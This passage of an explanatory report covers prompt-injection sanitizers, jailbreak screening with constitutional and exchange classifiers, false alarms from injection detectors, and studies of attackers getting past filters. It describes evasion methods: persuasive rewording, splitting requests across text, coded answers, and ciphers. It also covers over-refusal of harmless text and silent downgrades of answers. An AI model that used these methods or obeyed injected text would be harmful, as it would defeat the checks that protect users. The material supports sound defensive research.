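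Giving the sanitizer the user's request helps, but it makes the cleaned text specific to that request. For example, if a patient asks only for the diagnosis in a hospital discharge letter, DataFilter might delete the drug dosages as irrelevant. That wouldn't harm the answer, but if the system has kept only the cleaned letter, it can't answer a later question about dosage. It needs to keep the original and clean it again for each new request.

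Contracts are difficult for another reason. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on cleaning professional documents, suggests that a tagger like CommandSans may mistake the "shall" of a contract, or a phrase such as "management directs", for a command to the model. This is only a hypothesis. The CommandSans tests found no significant loss on harmless material, but they didn't cover legal or financial documents. Even a tiny error could be serious in those documents, because deleting "not" from a lease that says the tenant "shall not" sublet reverses the rule.

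Injected text can itself be important evidence. The Connecticut judge restricted the plaintiff's filing rights because of the hidden lines in the filings. If the court had read those filings through an assistant that silently removed the lines, it might never have learned of them. Finding the exact passage can also help identify the attacker, and Jia and colleagues propose using PromptLocate to trace malicious reviews to the accounts that posted them. A system that cleans legal or medical files should therefore keep the original unchanged and record what it removed and from where.

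Zhong and colleagues point out that methods which only neutralise an attack can't alert the user to it. Most of the sanitizers here could support a warning, because they identify the passage before deleting it. DataFilter returns only the clean copy, so the software would have to compare it with the original to find what was removed. Deployed products differ in what they tell the user. The reviewer would want to see the deleted passage and its page number so that she could report the author and check the deletion. Without that information, she would have to compare the review with the original paper to find out whether the sanitizer had also removed "The gain disappeared".

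## Screening for jailbreaks when the user is the adversary

In a jailbreak, the user wants the attack to work, unlike the reviewer, who benefits from a sanitizer because she wants the planted sentence removed. The user also chose the document and wrote the request, so knowing where text came from no longer helps separate trusted text from untrusted text.

A user's stated purpose is not evidence of their real one, because someone who wants to break into a computer can claim to be a security tester in much the same words a real tester would use. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how often such stories work. An uncensored open model reworded 7,826 harmful requests for three Claude models, and a jailbreak counted only if four of five judge models found the reply harmful. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates,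 worked at most 0.2% of the time on the two models tested against them. A single persuasive rewording worked 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. The last figure may be inflated, because Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker model, and the study didn't model all the filters of a finished product. Franco calls the remaining weakness "contextual, not lexical", meaning that it lies in the story around the request, so a filter for suspicious wording would catch little.

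Users also see every refusal and can try again, whereas someone who plants a sentence in a document rarely sees how the reviewer's assistant responded to it. When Franco's attacker model could rewrite its requests based on the replies, it succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of them, usually within one or two rewrites.

In a jailbreak, the assistant does what its user asked, so a detector that checks for a diverted task won't catch it. The harm is in the answer, so a filter can inspect the answer as well as the question.

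### Written rules and invented examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a filter, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same strategy works across the steps.

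The filter starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping to purify restricted chemicals is not. The developers then turn the list into a filter:

1. A model without training in refusal writes questions and answers for every category on the list.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
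3. The developers add harmless material, so that the filter doesn't learn to flag everything.
4. Two language models train on the result. The input classifier scores what the user sends, and the output classifier scores the answer after every token, so that the software can stop it partway.

When a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. But these classifiers cover only the subjects on their list, which doesn't include requests for a favourable review, so they would pass the sentence planted in the reviewer's paper.

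Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their figures shouldn't be combined. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for more than 3,000 hours, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. A software error made one report look like a success by letting through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

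The second version was practical. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In tests with no human attackers, automated jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time against it, compared with 86% against the model alone.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The filter held for five days, and then four participants got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that participants could learn from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. A company can also investigate accounts that repeatedly set off its filter and repair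 the filter during an attack, though Anthropic chose not to make repairs during the demonstration.

### Why the question alone is not enough

On a sample of prompts from the prototype's attackers, jailbreaks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's own training. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But an input classifier has to predict the answer from the prompt. Some of the best attempts against the prototype reworded a forbidden question so that it sounded innocent, and only the reply would reveal its real subject.

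Jailbreaks are harder to screen for in a long file. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a harmful request into pieces that are harmless on their own and spread them through a longer text, so the request appears only when the model puts the pieces together. A filter that reads only the file would have to try every way the pieces might fit together, and it is usually a smaller model than the one it protects.

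Checking the answer by itself leaves another gap, because a user can get the model to answer in terms that mean something harmful only to a reader who has seen the question. The request and the answer each look odd but harmless on their own, so neither the input classifier nor the output classifier blocks them.

Such disguises do make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

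The remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the user's input first, then keeps scoring the input and answer together as the model writes. The pieces of a scattered request often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them, and a substitute word is easier to interpret beside the text that introduced it. Anthropic did not need a new training method, since its input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier when it also received the answer.

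### A cheap check before a costly one

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, because a larger model now read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because each one uses only some extra compute and no user sees it.

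In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of the model that is writing the answer. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training it is awkward, because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may open with a harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling that paragraph harmless, so the loss weights each position by the probe's own score:

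L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), with wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the probe. The function σ turns the score into a probability, BCE is the penalty for a wrong probability, and τ, which is 1 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so calling the opening harmless adds almost nothing to the total penalty. If the exchange were harmless instead, nearly all of the penalty would come from the mistaken score of 3.

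When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on a small Claude model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. On a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The table compares the successive designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

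| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design without finding a universal jailbreak. A single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence by itself, since only about four would be expected at the first row's rate. The last three rows combined are stronger evidence for judging question and answer together, with eight jailbreaks where about 19 would be expected at that rate. But the protected models, and some of the questions and rewards, also changed between tests. No participant in the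 bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7%, and that refusals have fallen 87% since the 2025 system. Most of that fall came with the rebuilt version of the old design, which already had a refusal rate of only 0.073% (first row).

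OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues' description of the systems it published in 2025. A fast classifier first checks whether a text concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and only texts that do go on to a second check, which takes more compute. The first stage doesn't need to recognise a jailbreak, but it presumably sends many harmless texts, such as biology homework, to the second.

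### Falling back to a weaker model

Very low refusal rates are possible when the forbidden subject is narrow. Hacking is a much wider subject, and defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for releasing a model of this class.

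Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe and a second classifier for hacking requests, modelled on the earlier work except in how flagged requests are handled. In Claude's apps, a weaker model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers them, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

When a flagged request falls back to a weaker model, a false alarm does less harm because an honest user still gets an answer. An attacker gets only what the weaker model would have provided anyway. Anthropic can therefore flag many more requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, and reports that this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

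Anthropic has since widened the margin for cybersecurity and narrowed it for biology. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities that its filter should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the biology rules to allow more health and classroom questions, retrained the classifier, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about virology and drug design still fall back.

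Tests of the hacking filter at launch gave mixed results. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. In a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Contestants couldn't rewind the conversation after a block, so they had less freedom to retry than a real attacker might. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

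A visible fallback also lets attackers see that they have triggered the filter, which helps them adjust the next attempt. For requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic at first reduced Fable 5's usefulness without telling the user. Willison reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made these fallbacks visible too. Honest users need to know which model they are getting. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, for example, describes how independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused or sent to Opus 4.8.

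Anthropic now charges for some requests even when it blocks them before any answer, so some retries cost an attacker money. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies in the categories with the fewest false positives, including biology, but honest users whose requests are blocked there by mistake also pay.

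According to the same page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text that a user never typed can trigger a fallback. This coverage is necessary if attackers can put their requests in an upload, but text on a stranger's web page could also switch an honest user to a weaker model.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are working with Anthropic on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale scores what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding was minor by that standard, because every weaker model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

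### Pasted jailbreaks

A detector that scores only the pasted text can't distinguish a user who is attempting a jailbreak from one who is asking about it. A teacher may want a pupil's jailbreak explained, and a forum moderator may paste one to ask whether to delete it. Philosophers call this mentioning a sentence, as opposed to using it.

A classifier that reads the answer has more to go on.

| Request about the pasted jailbreak | What the answer would contain |
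|---|---|
| Do what it says | Forbidden information, if the model complies |
| Explain it | An account of what the text tries to do |
| Translate it | The same text in another language |
| Decide whether it breaks our forum's rules | A verdict and a reason |

Only the first answer has to be blocked in every case. The explanation is harmless if it stays general, but a user who then asks why the jailbreak fails and how to fix it is no longer just mentioning it. The translation gives the user a jailbreak in a second language. The risk is small if the original is already on a public forum, and a moderator may need the translation to do their job.

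The distinction between use and mention works for commands but not for information. A model can translate an order without obeying it, but it can't translate instructions for making a poison without passing them on. An answer can also seem only to discuss harmful content while actually providing it. Franco read a sample of the replies that the judges had confirmed as harmful, and roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark before supplying what the attacker wanted. A filter therefore has to check the whole answer, not just its opening.

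An exchange classifier can still wrongly flag the teacher's request, even though it reads the answer, because it scores the input before the answer begins. Its training examples include forbidden questions written in the style of known jailbreaks, and a pasted jailbreak may closely resemble them. A developer could measure this by combining the same pasted text with each of the four requests in the table and counting how often the filter treats them differently.

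For some requests, the surrounding text isn't enough to establish whether the request is legitimate. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's hacking safeguards lists education, questions about historical vulnerabilities and taking malware apart to study it as benign uses that the filter should allow. It puts breaking into systems to test them in a riskier category, where the legitimate and criminal versions differ only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. Fable 5 blocks these requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

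Evidence of intent then has to come from something other than the user's own claims about it. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme for access to Claude's Opus models, and Anthropic is starting to consider what it calls trust signals about the user's account. Earlier requests can also provide evidence, especially when a jailbreak builds up over many turns. Reviewers of Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra filters, found that it refused later requests in a propaganda campaign because of what the earlier ones had already produced.

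A moderation service can state its purpose in the system prompt, which forum users can't edit. Knowing where text came from is then useful again, because the assistant can treat a pasted jailbreak as untrusted content and judge it without following it. But this works only if the developer is honest. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants could write the system prompt themselves, and several of the most successful jailbreaks used it to set up a role-play.

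## Why harmless documents are flagged

When attacks are rare, almost all the documents a detector flags can be harmless, even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 1 document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents contain attacks. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 harmless documents, and about 9% of the flagged documents would contain attacks.

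The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (a × c) / (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of documents that contain an attack, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, half the alarms are real only if f is about equal to a × c. In this example, the detector could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless documents. Catching more attacks without lowering f barely helps, because even a detector that caught all 100 would still be wrong in 99% of its alarms.

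In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated what share of alarms would be real for a detector they had trained, which looked excellent on an ordinary test. The share would be 89% if one input in ten were an attack, but 7% if one in 1,000 were.

### How many documents contain attacks

The share of attacked documents is very uncertain and varies with the kind of document. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 1 in 124,000. That is probably an undercount, because the search covered only known phrases. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found hidden injections in a much larger share of résumés, 1%, though few of those contained an instruction.

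The table shows how much this matters for a detector that catches 95% of attacks.

| Share of documents attacked | Real alarms at 1% false positives | Real alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, studied web pages that a browser agent had read for its users over about a year. They took the roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's classifier had flagged and added a sample of pages that matched typical attack phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice and kept the pages that got at least four of the six votes. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. Because of the added pages, that percentage doesn't measure the classifier's own accuracy. But even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its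 flags would have been right.

The share can also change quickly. Google searched several snapshots of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### Words that detectors associate with attacks

A detector that has learned to associate the word "ignore" with attacks may flag a programmer who asks whether it's safe to ignore a warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test for this problem.

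Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in separate collections of attacks and ordinary prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed candidates that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. This left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu checked the sentences by hand.

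The 2024 detectors did badly on NotInject. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score on it, so the table also shows how many attacks each detector caught in a separate test.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, version 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a verdict | 13.3% | 79.1% |
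| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first version of Prompt Guard had a broad injection label, which may partly explain its result, since most NotInject sentences are prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged so few partly because it is designed to detect harmful requests, not injected instructions.

In *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026), Lek, Mălan and colleagues used NotInject to test eight newer filters, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. These are general safety filters, which look for harmful content. IBM's Granite flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word, 5.31% of those with two and 10.62% of those with three. From the one-word group to the three-word group, Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54% and WildGuard's from 0.88% to 2.65%. LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged nothing, and the other three flagged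 at most 2.65% in any group. Each group has only 113 sentences, so 0.88% is a single sentence, and Granite's rise is from two sentences to twelve.

Filters can flag other kinds of harmless text more often. Lek and colleagues also tested the filters on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard, which had made no mistakes on NotInject, flagged about 12% of these questions, and WildGuard flagged 23%.

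### Real documents

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) tested 15 injection detectors on longer and messier material, including 7,504 passages from emails, educational web pages and README files. Liu also collected the output of an agent's tools during simulated office and customer-service work. To make sure this output was harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present.

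One of the detectors was PIGuard, the later name of InjecGuard. The two versions gave matching scores on each input. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README passages and 29.5% of the tool outputs from AgentDojo, at least about twice its rate on NotInject. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool output confirming that a password had been updated.

If the system stops whenever the detector flags something, one false alarm can end a task. The table shows how often false alarms would have ended tasks. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

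| Detector | Ordinary passages flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

Protect AI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so its 43% flag rate on NotInject greatly overstates its errors on ordinary prose. But a low rate on prose is a poor guide to the rate on tool outputs. Rates on one kind of tool output were a better guide to rates on another, since most detectors with high rates in AgentDojo also had high rates in the customer-service tasks.

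Formatting seems to explain many of these errors. The README passages that PIGuard flagged were full of tables, badges and links. When Liu removed this markup, PIGuard's false positive rate on READMEs fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. On AgentDojo, removing the field names from tool outputs cut the rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the share of attacks caught. These figures are for the normal threshold. When the threshold was raised to allow only 1% false positives, PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks in the cleaned outputs.

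Horizon-Labs shows that a detector can catch most attacks with few false alarms. Its developers trained it on structured tool output with planted instructions, similar to the material in Liu's test, so it may do worse on contracts or school worksheets.

### Text about attacks

A paper on prompt injection usually quotes some prompt injections. If a researcher submits one to a conference, a filter may flag it because it contains the same phrases as a real attack. The filter would then be most likely to block papers by people who study prompt injection.

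When Google searched public web pages for typical attack phrases, most of what it found was harmless, including research papers, educational posts and security articles. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a similar result. Of the 27,860 phrase matches in its main collection, 12,075 were real injections. The matches came from 999 websites, and only 285 of those contained a real injection. The harmless matches included tutorials, news stories and code examples.

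Shire and Kim tested detectors on 872 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts, taken from public collections. Their best detector flagged 31% of them, compared with 1.2% of harmless prompts in an ordinary test. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so 31% isn't an estimate for everyday traffic. A simple list of attack patterns flagged 23% of a larger set of difficult harmless prompts, although it flagged almost nothing in the ordinary test and missed 96.5% of the attacks there.

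A detector that counts words shows what causes these errors. Words such as "disregard", "guidelines", "internal" and "hidden" raised its score. It rated a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking as 85% likely to be an attack.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. In one training run of the best detector, 32% of the difficult prompts scored above 0.9, well within the range of scores for real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors, and counted performance as acceptable if the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 0.95. At every acceptable threshold, the detectors flagged at least 22% of the 872 prompts on average.

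### Instructions that belong in the document

Many harmless documents contain commands, such as a request in an email to reply by Friday, a contract clause requiring the tenant to give notice, or an instruction in a manual to unplug the machine. These are addressed to people, but a detector that looks for commands may not distinguish them from commands addressed to a model. Among Shire and Kim's 872 prompts, the best detector flagged 59% of those with explicit instruction patterns, such as telling someone to act as a character or run a script, and 25% of the others.

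Web pages also contain many instructions for visitors, such as button labels and help text. Chen and colleagues made a clean copy of every attacked page in *BrowseSafe++* by removing only the injection. They asked language models which pages contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but the published scores imply it caught roughly 80% of attacks on HTML pages, compared with about 97% for GPT-6 Astra. The clean copies come from pages that had contained a real injection, so they may not be typical of the web.

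Some documents contain instructions that the assistant is meant to follow. A user who asks an assistant to fill in a form wants it to follow the form's directions, such as leaving section C blank if the applicant is under 18. A programmer wants a coding agent to run the tests the way the project's notes describe. Nakibly and Babo found that two thirds of the hidden texts addressed to AI on GitHub were legitimate messages of this kind.

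When a user asks an assistant to fill in a form, a detector that flags the form's instructions has correctly found them, but the user doesn't want them removed. If the user asks only for a summary, the assistant shouldn't fill in anything, and the form alone doesn't show which request the user made.

The author's purpose can also be hard to judge. Google found websites that asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. It counted these requests as benign but noted that they could easily become malicious, for example by sending users to another site.

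### Training on difficult harmless examples

Li and Liu designed InjecGuard to reduce errors from trigger words. They first trained an ordinary detector, then gave it each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't contain an attack, so the detector had to be biased against any token it flagged. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, and Li and Liu trained the detector again from scratch with the sentences included. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. Further training the original detector on the sentences, instead of starting from scratch, helped much less.

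GPT-4o-mini also generated NotInject, which may have made the remedy look better than it is. Shire and Kim's results support this suspicion. When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples about security to their training data, their best detector's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar examples they had written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 prompts from public collections. Detection in specialised fields such as medicine and law also became slightly worse. They didn't try training on harmless prompts from the same public collections, which might have worked better.

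Chen and colleagues trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on their pairs of attacked and clean pages. Because the two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, the detector can't tell them apart by subject or layout. The loss for a pair is:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is the clean one, and f is the detector's score. BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The last term penalizes scoring the two pages too close together, with m as the desired gap and λ as the term's weight. For example, if m is 1 and the attacked page scores 3, Softplus gives 0.97 when the clean page scores 2.5 and 0.007 when it scores −3.

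BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML, but 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format. This method requires a lot of data preparation. Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs for training, and many pages had to be rewritten and checked several times. The test pages came from the same process, so the detector may flag a larger share of clean pages from other sources.

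### Telling the detector the user's task

Giving a detector the user's request can increase false positives, even if the right verdict depends on that request. When Liu gave the request to a small detector called Sheltron, its false positive rate rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on AgentDojo outputs and from 4.4% to 69.7% on customer-service outputs. Sheltron's developers hadn't documented this use, so the detector may never have learned how to use the request.

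General language models can use the user's request without special training. Liu gave the request and one tool output to two such models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 54% to 78% of attacks in the agent tests. They caught fewer than Horizon-Labs did and needed more computing. Liu prompted them to look for unwanted actions and not to flag ordinary requests between people. One of the models caught only 1% of attacks that tried to change how the assistant answered the user's own question, so it would probably have missed the request for a favourable review.

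Giving the detector a label for the type of text can also reduce false positives. Sheltron accepts such a label, and its false positive rate on the customer-service outputs fell from 85.6% to 4.4% when Liu labelled them as tool results instead of "other".

### Warnings, second checks and appeals

A warning does less damage than a block because the user still gets the document. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google alerts users to prompt injections and asks them to confirm risky actions. But warnings take time to check. In the example at the start of this section, the detector raises 10,094 alarms at a false positive rate of 1%. Checking them at a minute each would take 168 hours and find 95 attacks. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false warnings in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it is real.

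A second check can reduce the number of alarms before a person sees them. In its web search, Google used Gemini to judge the intent of the suspicious text on each page that matched a phrase, and whether that text fitted the rest of the page. People then reviewed what remained. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms. About 86 attacks and 500 harmless documents would remain, so 15% of the alarms would be real, but the system would miss about 14 attacks instead of 5. The gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and both might flag a security tutorial.

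Some false alarms will remain, so users need a way to contest them, and it helps if they can see what caused the flag. Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard can hide each token in turn and recalculate the score. The tokens that lower the score most when hidden are the likely cause. Lek and colleagues suggest using this when a user reports a mistaken refusal, but they tested it by rewriting unsafe prompts, not by examining real complaints. An attacker can also use such an explanation to learn which words to change.

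### Who is affected

The clearest evidence of harmless text being flagged comes from articles and questions about security, which contain the words and phrases of real attacks. Text from teachers and forum moderators who paste a jailbreak to discuss it is probably flagged too, but these studies didn't measure how often.

Lawyers may also have harmless documents flagged. Shire and Kim's word-counting detector flagged 25% of texts from the European Court of Human Rights, compared with none of the medical texts and about 1% of the financial ones. A second detector also flagged 25% of the legal texts on average, but its rate varied widely between training runs.

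There is too little evidence to say how often filters flag harmless documents in languages other than English. Shire and Kim tested only English. NotInject includes some Chinese and Russian but is small. Published false positive rates may therefore not apply to documents in languages such as Persian or Tamil.

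## How attackers get past filters

An attacker needs only one wording that the filter lets through and the model follows. Such wordings exist because the filter and the model receive different input and interpret text differently.

### Gaps between the filter and the model

The filter and the model may receive different characters, and attacks that use invisible characters or look-alike letters depend on this difference. Developers can remove most of it by giving both the same cleaned text.

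The model can usually handle more languages and encodings than the filter. A large model picks up many languages, file formats and simple ciphers in general training, while a small classifier learns mostly from examples of attacks. Akhi's tests showed that such a classifier can do badly on languages and disguises missing from its training data. A filter can decode text before scoring it, but only from encodings its developer thought of. An attacker's disguise can't be too strange, though, because the model also has to decipher it.

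A filter may check only part of the text at a time. Many detectors process a long document in segments, so an instruction split across two segments may look harmless in each. An attacker can also spread an attack over several conversations.

Injected instructions are hardest to catch when they read like ordinary business notes, such as reminders of a new procedure. Many filters look for hostile wording, which these notes don't contain. A filter can interpret such a note correctly and still pass it, because nothing in the text shows whether the procedure exists.

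### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the October 2025 test that Willison summarised, and reported it in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tried to break 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result and revises the best attempts.

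- Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to choose replacement tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

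Three of the defences only change the prompt. Search beat two of these, spotlighting and repeating the user's request, at least 95% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three others retrain the model. On AgentDojo, search raised the attack success rate against one of them, Meta SecAlign, from a reported 2% to 96%.

The table shows how the four defences that are detectors did on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when there was no attack.

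| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to succeed | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini, the detectors mainly made the attacker try more often, and even PIGuard only raised the median from 13 queries to 46. PIGuard resisted best, but it also cut the share of tasks completed almost in half. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no detector, so a test that used only this attack would have given the unprotected model a perfect score. Search broke it in 75% of scenarios. (Protect AI's 81% isn't comparable with that, because Nasr and colleagues left out some attacks that this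 detector makes impossible.)

The human attackers did better still. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Only one scenario tested people against Prompt Guard, and on five of six models a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. The detector doesn't seem to have hindered people much, though this doesn't mean that it helped them, because different people may have attempted the two versions.

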